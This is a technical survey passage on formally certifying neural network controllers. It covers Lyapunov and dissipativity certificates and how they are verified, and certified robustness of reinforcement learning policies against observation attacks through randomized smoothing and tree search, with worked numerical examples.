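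Most of these methods search for violations using projected gradient descent. It starts from many random states, moves each in the direction that makes the violation worse, and returns any state that leaves the permitted box to the box's edge. Junnarkar and colleagues, in their 2026 work on adversarial training, store the worst violations and reuse them in later rounds so that the networks keep earlier corrections while learning new ones.

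Designers can also choose a form of V that is positive at every state except the target, so they only have to prove that V decreases. Junnarkar and colleagues, for example, multiply a quadratic function by a factor that a neural network can vary only between 0.5 and 1.5.

Step 6 usually uses bisection. Suppose the scalar loop's actuator output is limited to magnitude 1, and V = x². The level ρ = 16 passes because x = 4 moves to 3.8, and ρ = 36 fails because x = 6 moves to 6.2. The midpoint, 26, fails, then 21, 23.5 and 24.75 pass, and 25.375 fails. The true limit is ρ = 25, since the edge of the region of attraction is at |x| = 5. With a neural policy, each test may take minutes, so Junnarkar and colleagues run the gradient search first at every new level and call the verifier only if the search finds no violation.

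The certificate's validity depends only on the verification, so flawed training can leave the engineer without a certificate but can't produce a false one.

### Storage functions and supply rates

Under a disturbance V may rise, and dissipativity theory limits by how much. The control theorist Jan Willems set it out in 1972. It treats V as stored energy and calls it a storage function, which is never negative and is zero at the target. A second function, the supply rate s(w, e), sets how much energy may enter in one step. It depends on the disturbance w and on an output e that the designer wants to keep small. The loop is dissipative if, over any number of steps,

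V(final state) - V(starting state) ≤ the sum of s(w, e) over those steps.

Junnarkar and colleagues define robust dissipativity for a stated region of states, a stated range of disturbances and a stated set of uncertain components. It requires two things of every trajectory that starts in the region:

- The trajectory stays in the region, whatever the permitted disturbances and components do.
- The energy inequality holds, with the same V in every case.

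The verifier checks that, after one step from any state in the region V(x) ≤ ρ, the new value of V is at most ρ and the change in V is at most s(w, e). The second condition alone would not be enough, because it lets V rise when the disturbance supplies energy, and repeated disturbances could carry the state out of the region.

The choice of supply rate determines what the certificate claims.

| Supply rate | Resulting claim |
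|---|---|
| γ²w² - e² | The L2 gain from disturbance to output is at most γ |
| 0 | V never rises for any permitted component, which gives robust stability |
| w × e | The loop is passive: it never gives out more energy than it has stored and received |

In the scalar loop with disturbance w and output e = x, take V = 2x² and s = 4w² - x². The supply minus the change in V is

4w² - x² - [2(0.5x + w)² - 2x²] = 2(w - 0.5x)²,

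which is never negative. Adding up the steps, the total of x² is at most four times the total of w², plus the starting value of V. The L2 gain is therefore at most 2, the value given in the first section.

The earlier proof for hidden motor dynamics that distort the command by up to 30% corresponds to a supply rate of zero. (Such a rate only rules out a rise in V. Convergence requires V to fall strictly, as it did there.)

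Ordinary Lyapunov stability is thus a special case of dissipativity, and the same verifier can check all the claims in the table. The verifier is needed for nonlinear plants because they do not usually allow a simple algebraic proof like the one above.

### A pendulum with a weak motor

Junnarkar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg and a length of 0.5 m. The motor can deliver at most 0.75 newton metres (Nm) of torque, about 2% more than gravity exerts when the pendulum is horizontal. The policy is a recurrent network with eight neurons and two internal states. With the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, the whole loop has four state variables.

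One study started with a policy and a quadratic Lyapunov function V, designed by solving matrix inequalities as a semidefinite program, and computed the certified region in four ways. The first used matrix inequalities, with quadratic constraints to bound the sine in the gravity term, the motor limit and the network's activations. The second checked the same policy and V with alpha-beta-CROWN, which bounds those functions directly. The other two also used alpha-beta-CROWN, one after retraining V alone and the other after retraining V and the policy together.

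One experiment allowed a disturbance torque of up to 0.075 Nm and required an L2 gain of at most 100 from that torque to the angle and angular velocity. The other required stability with no disturbance, but with an unknown component that could change the delivered torque by up to 25%. The areas below are in radians times radians per second. The times include training and verification on a desktop computer with an Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card.

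| Method | Disturbance torque: area | Minutes | 25% input uncertainty: area | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Direct verification, same policy and V | 8.2 | 9 | 6.0 | 21 |
| Direct verification, V retrained | 10.8 | 36 | 7.1 | 106 |
| Direct verification, policy and V retrained | 12.5 | 32 | 8.1 | 115 |

Most of the gain came from the change of verifier. Direct verification certified an area 51 times as large as the matrix inequalities did under the disturbance torque, for the same policy and V. Training both networks added another 52%. But computing time rose from about two seconds to half an hour in one experiment and almost two hours in the other.

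The factor of 51 is specific to this comparison. The matrix inequalities used a fixed quadratic V from a design that ignored the motor limit, and the calculation only looked for the largest level set of this V that could be certified. A search that also adjusted this V might have certified a larger region. The full improvement, a factor of 78 in area, corresponds to a region about nine times as wide in each direction.

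Gravity also limits the region. A steady disturbance of 0.075 Nm leaves the motor with 0.675 Nm, which can lift the pendulum directly back from rest only if it leans less than about 67 degrees. In the other experiment, the weakest permitted motor delivers 0.56 Nm, so the limit is about 50 degrees. Part of the drop from 12.5 to 8.1 is therefore due to the weaker motor, and no proof method could recover that part.

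The gradient search also gives a rough estimate of how much more area the verifier could have certified. For the jointly trained networks in the disturbance experiment, the search found no violations up to an area of 13.1, while the certified area was 12.5. Unless the search missed violations, a perfect verifier would have certified about 5% more area with this V. Certifying a larger region would require a different V or a different policy.

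The certificates guarantee less than readers may infer from the areas. An L2 gain of 100 is a weak requirement here, because a steady torque of 0.075 Nm could hold the angle at 7.5 radians, more than a full turn, without violating it. The useful guarantee is that the state provably never leaves the certified region. The areas are also projections. An angle and angular velocity count as certified if some setting of the policy's two internal states puts the combined state inside the region, so a policy that always starts with its memory at zero might be covered from fewer starting angles and velocities.

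In the second experiment, an error of 25% corresponds to a gain increase of 1.9 decibels or a decrease of 2.5 decibels, well short of the customary 6-decibel margin. The uncertain component can be nonlinear and can change from step to step, which a classical gain margin does not cover, but its effect must stay within 25% of the command at every instant. A delay violates this limit because the motor still delivers the old torque when the command has just returned to zero. A motor whose torque takes time to build up also violates it. Junnarkar and colleagues name integral quadratic constraints, which limit such effects over time, as future work.

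### Choosing networks that are easier to certify

Wei and colleagues remove the search over disturbances from the verifier's task. In continuous time, a disturbance changes the rate at which V moves by at most the steepness of V in the disturbance's direction times the disturbance's largest size. Adding that product to the nominal rate gives the worst case in a single formula. For example, if dx/dt = -0.5x + d with |d| at most 0.1, and V = x², then

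dV/dt ≤ -x² + 0.2|x|,

which is negative whenever |x| is above 0.2. The limit on the disturbance may depend on the state, so it can also represent a modelling error that grows with distance from the target.

Wei and colleagues fix the Lipschitz constants of both their networks in advance. They use these constants and the layers' weights to derive limits on the second and third derivatives of V, which make the bounds tighten faster as the verifier cuts the state space into smaller boxes. Halving a box's width cuts the error to a half for a bound that uses only the Lipschitz constant, to a quarter with a limit on the second derivative, and to an eighth with a limit on the third. They report much shorter verification times and tested the method on six simulated systems, including a planar quadrotor and a robot arm.

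Limiting the Lipschitz constant of V barely restricts the choice of V on a bounded region, because multiplying a valid V by a small constant leaves it valid. A policy cannot be rescaled in the same way, because rescaling changes its actions. Wei and colleagues suggest giving the policy a larger limit.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli instead compared different forms of V and had the most success with a Polyak-Łojasiewicz network. It passes the state x through a network G and sets V(x) to half the squared distance between G(x) and G(0). G is constructed so that the distance between any two outputs is at least μ times and at most ν times the distance between their inputs. V therefore lies between ½μ²|x|² and ½ν²|x|², and the ratio of ν to μ limits how elongated its level sets can be.

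They trained five times with each form of V on an inverted pendulum. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz network gave an average certified area of 821, compared with 324 for an ordinary quadratic V. On a second task, steering a vehicle along a circular path, the quadratic V averaged 55.8 and the Polyak-Łojasiewicz network 24.2. The four other neural forms did worse on average than the quadratic in both tasks. A more flexible V can fit the plant in more ways but can also fail in more ways outside the states it was trained on, so a quadratic V is worth trying first.

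The certified area was especially small when the level sets were elongated. In single pendulum runs, it was 1,511 when ν was twice μ and 232 when ν was 32 times μ.

These areas are not a basis for comparing the method with that of Junnarkar and colleagues. The pendulum has the same mass and length, but its motor is eight times as strong and there is no disturbance. The training region includes angles of up to 12 radians, almost two full turns.

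A certificate for an exact model, like those of Ledesma Martin and Pauli, leaves some room for error, but how much depends on the state. In the scalar loop with an unlimited actuator, V = x² keeps falling as long as the error in the next state is below 0.5|x|. With an actuator limit of 1, the state 4.9 moves to 4.88, so an error of 0.02 is enough to stop the decrease. Enlarging the certified region to its limit leaves no room for error at the edge. An engineer who expects disturbances has to include them in the certificate's conditions, which makes the region smaller.

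### How hard the check is

Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hyperlyve* that checking a neural Lyapunov function V is co-NP-complete when V is a ReLU network. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof, which here is a single state at which V violates a Lyapunov condition. Nobody knows a comparably short proof for "yes" in general. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every other problem in co-NP, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

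The preprint considers separately whether V is positive everywhere except at the target and whether it falls along the trajectories. For the second question, Yarbrough and colleagues start from a 1987 result by Katta Murty and Santosh Kabadi that it is NP-complete to decide whether a quadratic function is zero or more at some point of a polytope. If V rises at a rate of 1 along every coordinate within the polytope, and the right-hand sides of the plant equations add up to the quadratic function, then V's rate of change equals that function. A method that can find violations of the decrease condition can therefore also solve Murty and Kabadi's problem.

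This part of the argument does not explain how to make such a V positive throughout the rest of the region, or how to rule out violations elsewhere that would give a misleading answer. The proof needs these steps, though its conclusion is plausible because earlier work had shown that deciding stability is NP-hard for some simple nonlinear systems.

The cases engineers care about may still be feasible to verify, even though the problem is hard in the worst case. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so Hyperlyve, the program described in the preprint, lists all the regions of the state space on which V is linear and checks them in parallel. On each region, V is positive if it is positive at the corners (apart from the target). The slope of V is constant there, so only the plant and the policy still need to be bounded.

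The table gives results for several systems. The first time listed includes training V and repeated verification, while the other times cover verifying one finished V. Hyperlyve ran on a 64-core processor, and the other two verifiers had a graphics processor.

| System | States | Linear regions of V | Hyperlyve with training | Hyperlyve alone | alpha-beta-CROWN | Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
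| Pendulum with a neural policy | 2 | 37 | 11 s | 6.5 s | 14.7 s | 6.9 s |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 10,868 | 43 s | 11.7 s | 32.7 s | 8.4 s |
| Two-link arm with a neural policy | 4 | 3,010 | 3,194 s | 143 s | over an hour | over an hour |
| Epidemic on a network | 10 | 107 | 77 s | about 3 s | over an hour | over an hour |

The arm was much harder than the epidemic model, despite having fewer than half as many states. Its equations contain products of trigonometric functions and its policy has four hidden layers of 64 neurons, whereas the epidemic model has quadratic equations and no neural policy. A method that "scales to ten states" therefore may not handle a ten-state robot. The developers ran these tests themselves, on plants with fixed equations and no disturbance. Uncertain parameters and disturbances would add dimensions to every region.

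The domain that Yarbrough and colleagues call certified needs some care as well. The program's tests establish that V is zero at the target, positive elsewhere in a given box, and falling throughout the box. None of them establishes that trajectories stay in the box. One of their examples is the system

dx₁/dt = -x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = -x₂,

on the box where both states lie between -10 and 10. From the corner (10, 10), x₁ leaves the box at once and climbs to about 8,100 before returning. This system is known to return to the target from everywhere, but a V checked only inside the box cannot prove it. What the tests do prove is convergence from any level set of V that fits inside the box. Li and colleagues include the missing condition for plants in continuous time: wherever the level set touches the side of the box, the state must not be moving outward.

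### Common failures

Near the target, V and its decrease both shrink to zero, but rounding errors and the slack in the verifier's bounds may not, so even a correct V can fail the check. Example code in the tutorial by Li and colleagues therefore accepts violations of up to 0.000001. This tolerance acts like a small disturbance that can add as much as 0.000001 to V at each step. With V = x² and κ = 0.1, as in their code, the proof shows only that the state settles within about 0.003 of the target.

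Other programs leave out a small region around the target. According to Yarbrough and colleagues, its radius is 0.000001 in Hyperlyve, about 0.0001 in Fossil and about 0.01 in LyZNet. Junnarkar and colleagues leave out a ball with a radius of about 0.03. Ledesma Martin and Pauli point out that a proof with such a gap does not establish convergence to the target itself.

A verifier that excludes a region around the target can miss a real instability there. The policy u = -0.7x + 0.1 sin(10x), from the previous section, makes the target unstable and leaves the state near 0.19 or -0.19. If the verifier excluded every state within 0.2 of the target, V = x² would still pass. An engineer can rule out such an instability by linearising the loop at the target, proving that the linear loop is stable, and showing that the excluded region lies where the linear analysis is valid. If persistent disturbances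 would keep the state away from the target anyway, it is enough to show that the state can't leave a set slightly larger than the excluded region.

A second kind of failure is a correct certificate for a region too small to be useful, often because of the shape of V. Suppose the true region of attraction is a disk of radius 1 and V = x₁² + 100x₂². The largest level set that fits inside is an ellipse with semi-axes 1 and 0.1, which has a tenth of the disk's area. Training can shrink the region further, because that is an easy way to remove violations. On the two-link arm, Yarbrough and colleagues found that an earlier method certified only a vanishingly small region in two runs and nothing in the others.

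Junnarkar and colleagues counter this by adding a training penalty whenever chosen states around the original region fall outside the new level set. They also simulate trajectories from a wider box and extend the training region to include those that converge. Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave the networks unchanged and verify successive rings of states around the original box until one fails. This takes only about two minutes on their pendulum, but it requires V to decrease throughout the box, including its corners. Li and colleagues consider this requirement too conservative and check only the states inside the level set.

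Finally, the verifier may run out of time without an answer. Candidates that are almost correct are often the hardest to check, because their few remaining violations occupy little space. For an early candidate on the two-link arm, Yarbrough and colleagues report that all three verifiers found a violation in under three seconds. For a later candidate with a single faulty region, alpha-beta-CROWN needed 53 minutes, Vibecheck found nothing within an hour, and Hyperlyve took 13 seconds.

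The next step depends on why the verifier stopped. If a longer gradient search finds a violation, the candidate is wrong and needs more training. If the search finds nothing, the engineer can try a slightly smaller level set, since V often decreases least near the edge, or a smaller network for V. The engineer can also train on the verifier's bounds. Li and colleagues note that these bounds are differentiable, so training can favor networks that are easy to verify as well as correct at sampled states.

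## Certifying the actions and rewards of reinforcement learning policies

Searching for a Lyapunov function requires equations for the plant. Many policies are trained in simulators that can't be reduced to a few equations, and some of these policies read camera images with thousands of pixels. To certify them, researchers borrowed methods from image classification, where an adversary can make a network mislabel a picture by changing it slightly. The adversary may replace the true observation with any point in a norm ball around it, which is the uncertainty set. The methods usually assume that the plant behaves exactly as simulated. They certify the policy's action or its total reward, so a further argument is needed to draw conclusions about stability.

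### Choosing the action with the best worst case

For each action a available in state s, a Q-network computes an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward that will follow. The policy takes the action with the highest estimate. If the observation is slightly wrong, the highest estimate may belong to a bad action.

Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed how the policy chooses actions. At each step, their method takes an observation and a limit on the error in each component of that observation. It uses straight-line bounds on the neurons, like those described earlier, to compute a lower bound on each action's value over every state the observation could represent. The policy takes the action with the highest lower bound.

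Suppose a network assigns a value of 10 to driving on and 6 to braking. Because of sensor error, the obstacle could be anywhere in a range of positions. Across that range, the value of driving on lies between -20 and 12, and the value of braking lies between 5 and 7. The ordinary policy drives on, and the robust policy brakes.

Everett and colleagues point out that certificates for classifiers usually only indicate that the answer is sensitive to small changes. A controller still has to act, some wrong actions are far worse than others, and each action changes what the controller observes next. In simulations of pedestrian avoidance, pole balancing and the Atari game Pong, their rule made a trained policy more robust to noise and adversaries.

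However, the lower bound applies to the network's estimate, which may be wrong. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) raised this objection to the 2019 version of the method in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, and set out to bound the true reward instead.

### Randomized smoothing

The approach adapts randomized smoothing, a technique for classifiers that requires running the network but not analysing its weights. It adds random noise to the input and records how often some event occurs. If the noise is much larger than the adversary's change to the input, the noisy inputs have almost the same distribution with or without the change, so the event must occur almost as often.

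With Gaussian noise, the calculation is exact. Let the noise have standard deviation σ, and let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. An event with probability p might consist of the noise staying below a threshold, which must then be σΦ⁻¹(p). If an adversary shifts the input by B towards the threshold, the probability drops to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) - B/σ).

No other event with the same initial probability can lose more from a shift of that size.

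Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, applied this idea to the actions of Q-networks. Their procedure for a single state has four steps:

1. Add many samples of Gaussian noise to the observation and average each action's value over the samples.
2. Rescale the averages so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1.
3. Take a lower confidence limit q₁ for the best action and an upper limit q₂ for the runner-up.
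4. Compute the certified radius, r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(q₁) - Φ⁻¹(q₂)).

The smoothed policy chooses its action using the averaged values, and no change to the observation smaller than r can alter that action. For example, if σ = 0.1 and the rescaled averages are exactly 0.8 and 0.5, r is 0.042. Estimating each average from 10,000 samples with 95% confidence lowers r to 0.038.

The range of a Q-network's values isn't known in advance, so Wu and colleagues estimate it from a set of states and clip the network's output to that range. The formula then holds for the clipped values even if the estimate is poor. More noise (a larger σ) makes the averaged values change more slowly with the observation, but it also shrinks the gap between the values of the best action and the runner-up, so the best σ depends on the task.

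### A lower bound on total reward

A certificate for the whole episode can hold even if some actions change. In Pong, a wrong move hardly matters unless the ball is close to the paddle. Kumar and colleagues give the adversary a total budget B for the episode. If ε_t is the change to the observation at step t, the square root of the sum of all |ε_t|² may be at most B. The adversary can spread the budget evenly over the steps or save it for the critical ones.

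The policy adds a fresh sample of noise to each observation before acting. If the total reward reaches a given threshold with probability at least p without an adversary, it does so with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) - B/σ) under any attack within the budget B. With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.99, this lower bound is 0.91 for a budget of 0.2, 0.63 for 0.4, and 0.25 for 0.6.

Applying the formula at every threshold and adding up the results gives a bound on the average reward. This is simple in Cartpole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 for each step the pole stays up, for up to 200 steps. The average reward is the sum of the probabilities of surviving to step 1, step 2 and so on. If each probability is at least 0.99 without an attack, an adversary with B = σ cannot push the average below 181.

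The number of test episodes also limits the result. Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and certified each of the 200 survival probabilities with 99.975% confidence, so that all 200 hold together with 95% confidence. Even if no episode had failed, they could not have certified a survival probability above about 0.9992. The certified average would then be about 197 for B = σ and about 110 for B = 3σ. With a million episodes, the budget that halves the certified reward would rise only from about 3.1σ to 4.3σ.

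### An adversary that watches the policy

In classification, the adversary chooses its change before the noise is drawn, so the distribution of noisy inputs shifts without changing shape. In a control loop, the policy's first action may reveal the first noise sample, and the adversary can use it to choose its second change. Suppose the adversary adds 1 to the second measurement only if the first noise sample was positive. Then the two noisy measurements together no longer follow a shifted Gaussian distribution, so the proof for classifiers fails.

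Kumar and colleagues repair the proof as follows:

1. An adversary gains nothing by choosing at random, because at least one of its possible sequences of choices does as much damage as the average. It is enough to consider adversaries whose changes follow from what they have seen.
2. Fix everything that has happened up to a late step. The remaining budget is then a known number. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so against the worst-case event only the size of the remaining changes matters. The adversary loses nothing by spending all of the remaining budget at that step and along one coordinate.
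3. Repeat the argument backwards to the first step. The whole budget is now a shift of B in one number, and the formula for a single Gaussian applies.

The adversary at the end of this proof gives a bound that holds for all policies and tasks, though this adversary is not the strongest attack on a real policy. To show that the bound cannot be improved without assuming more about the task, Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game in which the entire reward depends on whether the first noisy coordinate is below a threshold.

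The bound allows for a task in which the first error spoils everything that follows. Real tasks are rarely so fragile, but the bound does not account for recovery from errors. In Pong, for example, an error in one round barely affects the next. When Kumar and colleagues ended the game after one goal, typically about 100 steps, the certified reward was higher than the reward that an undefended policy earned under attack, but this was no longer true when the game continued until one side had 21 goals.

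In a stable control loop, the effect of each error also decays over time. In the scalar loop, a sensor error of at most 0.1 per step moves the state by at most 0.14, however long it lasts. Over 100 steps, that error can reach a total size of 0.1 × √100 = 1, so keeping B/σ at 1 requires noise with σ = 1. This noise gives the state a standard deviation of about 0.81, almost six times the largest displacement the adversary could cause. Over 10,000 steps, σ would have to be 10. For a linear loop with a persistent sensor error, the methods of the earlier sections give a better guarantee without adding noise.

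### Certificates for whole trajectories compared

In the reward certificates of *CROP*, the adversary can change every observation by up to ε. The total change over H steps is then at most ε√H, which replaces B. Wu and colleagues derive two bounds from this. The first subtracts from the average reward a term proportional to the whole range of possible rewards. The second bounds a percentile of the reward. The median under attack is no lower than the clean reward at percentile Φ(-ε√H/σ), which is the 16th percentile when ε = 0.01, H = 100 and σ = 0.1. For the same attack, the first bound subtracts 80% of the reward range and so guarantees very little.

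Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) object in *ReCePS* that these bounds do not cover an adversary that reacts to earlier steps. The proofs treat the attack as a fixed sequence of changes, so covering a reacting adversary requires Kumar and colleagues' argument.

*CROP* also contains a search that avoids this problem. At each state, it computes which actions an adversary with limit ε could induce, follows each of them in the simulator, and builds a tree of possible trajectories. The lowest total reward in the tree is the certified reward. Raising ε adds branches where the policy was least certain. The environment must be deterministic, and the tree can grow quickly. If two actions are possible at each of 20 successive steps, there are about a million trajectories. The search limits this growth by pruning branches and reusing earlier results.

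They certified policies from nine training methods on the Atari games Pong and Freeway, on Cartpole and on a highway-driving simulation. On Freeway, the certified reward from the tree search equalled the reward under a gradient-based attack for several policies over a wide range of ε, so neither the certificate nor the attack could have been much better there. On Pong, the search gave useful bounds only for small changes and little noise. RadialRL, which trains against a bound on the worst-case loss, did best on Freeway, and SA-MDP, which penalises changes in the preferred action, did best on Pong.

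Mu and colleagues replace the thresholds of policy smoothing with a single optimisation. They bound how far an attack can shift the probability distribution of trajectories, measured by an f-divergence, then find the lowest average reward that any distribution within that bound could give. The problem is convex, so standard software can solve it. With other divergences and other noise, the method also covers changes whose summed absolute size is limited and an adversary that replaces a limited number of actions. The second extension is useful in control because it can represent a faulty actuator.

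They report tighter bounds than Kumar and colleagues for the original, Euclidean budget. Any gain must come from using fewer approximations when the number of episodes or thresholds is limited, rather than from the divergence itself. When the whole distribution of clean rewards is known, the threshold formula is already exact, because one can build a one-step game that loses as much as the formula allows at every threshold at once. Some divergences give weaker guarantees. With p = 0.99 and B = σ, for example, the commonly used Kullback-Leibler divergence guarantees a probability of only 0.78, while the threshold formula guarantees 0.91.

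CAROL, which Chenxi Yang, Greg Anderson and Swarat Chaudhuri published in 2023, learns a model of the environment along with the policy. Instead of relying on noise, it passes sets of states through both, as in the reachability methods described earlier, to compute a lower bound on the total reward. This bound also guides the training. The method handles continuous actions, such as the torques of a simulated walking robot. Its certificate holds for the real plant only if the model's error is also bounded.

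| Method | What the adversary may do | What the certificate guarantees | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-value bounds (2020) | Change each observation within a ball | The network's value for the chosen action is above a stated number | The network's estimate may be wrong |
| CROP, single state (2021) | Change one observation by less than r | The action stays the same | Covers only the states checked |
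| CROP, percentile (2021) | Change every observation by up to ε, in a fixed sequence | A percentile of the total reward | Weakens with the square root of the episode's length |
| CROP, tree search (2021) | Change every observation by up to ε | The lowest total reward | Deterministic environments with few branches |
| Policy smoothing (2021) | Spend a total budget over the episode, reacting to the past | The average reward, or the probability of an event | Gives no credit for recovering from errors |
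| CAROL (2023) | Change each observation within a box | The lowest total reward in a learned model | The model's error |
| f-divergence (2023) | Spend a total budget, or replace a few actions | The average reward | The choice of divergence |

### Training for a larger certificate

Kumar and colleagues trained their policies with the same kind of noise that they used for certification, but did not train directly for a large certificate. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to the training loss that widens the gap between the values of the best action and the runner-up. Adding this term to ordinary Q-learning made the network overestimate its rewards, so they train a second network without the term and train the first to choose the same actions while widening the gaps. Policy smoothing then certifies the finished policy, so the guarantee does not depend on whether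 the training worked as intended.

They tested the method on Cartpole, highway driving and three Atari games (one-goal Pong, Freeway and Bank Heist), using 10,000 episodes for each certificate. The largest improvement was on a version of Cartpole in which the policy sees the last five observations. With σ = 0.4, the certified reward was twice that of ordinary noisy training for budgets between 0.2 and 1. The improvements on the Atari games were smaller. Training took about twice as long in most cases. For Freeway, it took 30 hours on a graphics processor instead of 15.

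Wang and colleagues also attacked each policy in 1,000 episodes. The rewards under attack were higher than the certified rewards, as they must be if the certificate is correct and the test is large enough. Part of the difference may come from weak attacks. Wang and colleagues note that their attacks use the budget from the first step instead of saving it for the steps that matter most. Kumar and colleagues earlier found a similar difference and could not tell whether the certificate was loose or the attack was weak.

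The budgets are small for images. The largest attack on the Atari games had a total size of 0.35, where 1 is the full range of a pixel from black to white. Spread evenly over all 7,056 pixels and 100 frames, it would change each pixel by about a tenth of one grey level out of 255. The adversary could instead use it all to change one pixel in one frame by about a third of the range. Such budgets describe a precise attack of limited total size better than fog or a dirty lens, which alter many pixels in every frame.

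### Robust actions in an unstable loop

A policy's certified radius does not, on its own, show whether the loop is stable. The policy u = 0 always takes the same action, so its radius is unlimited, but a deviation in the uncontrolled scalar loop grows about sixfold in ten steps. The policy u = -0.7x stabilizes the loop, but its radius is zero because any change in the measurement changes its action.

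Policies with a few discrete actions have a similar problem near the target. To hold an unstable plant at its target, a policy must push in opposite directions on either side of it. The smoothed values change continuously with the observation, so somewhere in between, two actions have equal values and the certified radius is zero. Wang and colleagues' measurements on Cartpole are consistent with this. Over 10,000 episodes, the smallest gap in value between the best two actions was never more than about 0.0002, even after training designed to widen it.

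Such a policy can still control the plant safely. Suppose the policy in the scalar loop always pushes with strength 1 against the measured deviation, and the sensor error is at most 0.1. It can push the wrong way only when the state is within 0.1 of the target, and the next state is then at most 1.2 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.12 away. From anywhere else between -1.12 and 1.12, the correct push keeps the state inside that interval. The state never settles at zero, but it stays within these bounds even though a tiny measurement error can reverse the action at the target.

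Reward certificates leave a different gap, because a policy can earn a high reward even when the loop is unstable. If the reward only penalizes control energy, u = 0 earns the maximum even if the loop diverges. A reward for staying upright covers only the steps in the episode, so in a 200-step Cartpole episode, a policy that always fails at step 201 can earn a perfect score. Discounting does not solve this, because it gives late failures little weight. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount of 0.99, staying upright forever earns a total of 100, and falling at step 500 earns 99.3.

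An average also does not show how failures are distributed. The certified average of 181 out of 200 could mean that one run in eleven fails immediately and the rest succeed, or that every run ends slightly early. These outcomes differ greatly for a walking robot or an aircraft.

Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, argue that safety has to be defined on the true state, such as the positions of cars, because nobody can specify a crash in raw pixels. They split the policy into a network that estimates the state from the image and another that chooses an action from that estimate. Given a limit on the image error, they bound the possible estimates and then the possible actions, and simulate where those actions lead. If none of the simulated trajectories reaches an unsafe state, the policy is safe up to the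 last step examined. This guarantee covers the plant itself, though again only for a finite time.

### When the certificates do bear on failure

A certificate for actions can support a stability proof if it limits how much the action changes. Suppose that at every state in some region, a measurement error of up to ε changes the action by at most ρ. The loop with the faulty sensor then behaves like the loop with a perfect sensor and an action disturbance of at most ρ. The proof must still show that the loop tolerates this disturbance without leaving the region.

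The input-to-state condition from the previous section does this. In the scalar loop, a sensor error of ε = 0.1 gives a limit of ρ = 0.07 on the action, and the state settles within 0.14 of zero. If the actuator's strength can fall to 0.5, the loop recovers more slowly, and the same sensor error can keep the state 0.23 from zero. With one step of delay and b = 1.5, the loop diverges even though the limit on the action is the same.

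The limit on the action has to hold throughout the region. *CROP* computes its radii only at the states on a given trajectory, but a disturbance may take the plant to states between or beyond them. An engineer can cover these states by bounding the network's output over boxes of states, as in the earlier sections.

A reward certificate gives information about failure if the reward depends on whether failure occurs. In Cartpole, a total reward of at least t means that the pole was still up at step t, so the certified probability of reaching that reward is also a certified probability of the pole staying up that long. Kumar and colleagues' theorem applies to any event that either happens or does not happen during an episode, so an engineer can instead certify the probability that the state never enters a forbidden region and ends in a set from which the control loop is known to recover.

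In the scalar loop with an actuator limited to 1, the interval from -3 to 3 lies well inside the region of attraction. Suppose tests of the smoothed policy show with high confidence that the state is in this interval at step 50 in at least 99.9% of episodes. Under an attack with B = σ, the state is still in the interval at that step with probability at least 98.2%. If the attack and the added noise then stop, every state in the interval returns to zero, so the probability that the loop fails to recover is at most 1.8%. This bound holds at the confidence level of the tests and for the plant used in them.

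The last step requires a stability proof for the policy without noise, on a region that contains the final set. If the sensor error continues after step 50, the proof must account for it. If the Gaussian noise continues, the state will eventually leave any bounded region, because a long enough run will contain a sequence of large samples that drives it out. A plant whose actuator strength or delay differs from the simulator's also needs its own tests or a proof that covers the difference, because these certificates cover only changes to the policy's observations or, in Mu and colleagues' extension, its actions.

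## Certificates when the uncertainty is random

Randomized smoothing gets its probabilities from noise that the policy adds to its own observations, but in many control loops the plant or its surroundings are already random. Suppose the actuator in the scalar loop misses each command with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. The state halves when the actuator responds and grows by a factor of 1.2 when it doesn't. No certificate can guarantee stability for every sequence of missed commands, because the state would diverge if the actuator missed them all. But long runs of missed commands are rare, and an engineer who knows their probability can still bound the chance of failure.

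### Functions that fall on average

A supermartingale certificate is a non-negative function V of the state whose expected value falls at each step. Unlike a Lyapunov function, V may sometimes rise. In the loop with ignored commands, V(x) = x² qualifies because its expected next value is

0.9 × 0.25x² + 0.1 × 1.44x² = 0.369x².

Suppose the state starts within 1 of the target and failure means reaching a distance of 10. V then starts at 1 or less, and failure requires V to reach 100. The chance that this ever happens is at most 1%:

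1. Follow V until it first reaches 100, then freeze it at the value it has. Freezing cannot raise the average, so the expected value stays at or below 1 at all times.
2. Let q be the chance that V has reached 100 by step T. V is never negative, so its expected value is at least 100q.
3. Therefore 100q is at most 1, and q is at most 1%. The result is the same for every T, so it covers all future time.

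The bound can be very conservative. The function V = x¹² also falls on average, to 0.89 of its value, and failure requires it to reach 10¹². By the same argument, the chance of failure is then at most one in a trillion. The true chance is about one in ten trillion, because the quickest way for x to get from 1 to 10 is thirteen ignored commands in a row.

All these numbers depend on the noise model. If a loose cable makes the failures come in bursts, the command after an ignored one might be ignored with a probability of 80%. The actuator may still ignore one command in ten overall, but the chance that it ignores the first thirteen is then 0.1 × 0.8¹², or about 0.7%.

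Some control loops with random uncertainty have no certificate of this kind. With Gaussian noise at every step, for example, the state has a 100% chance of eventually leaving any bounded region. The claim must then be limited to a stated number of steps or to the time before the state reaches a target.

### Neural supermartingales

For a neural policy on a nonlinear plant, V can be a second neural network. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues trained such networks in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021), using an idea computer scientists had developed to prove that randomised programs eventually stop. At every state outside a target set, V must fall by at least a fixed amount ε on average.

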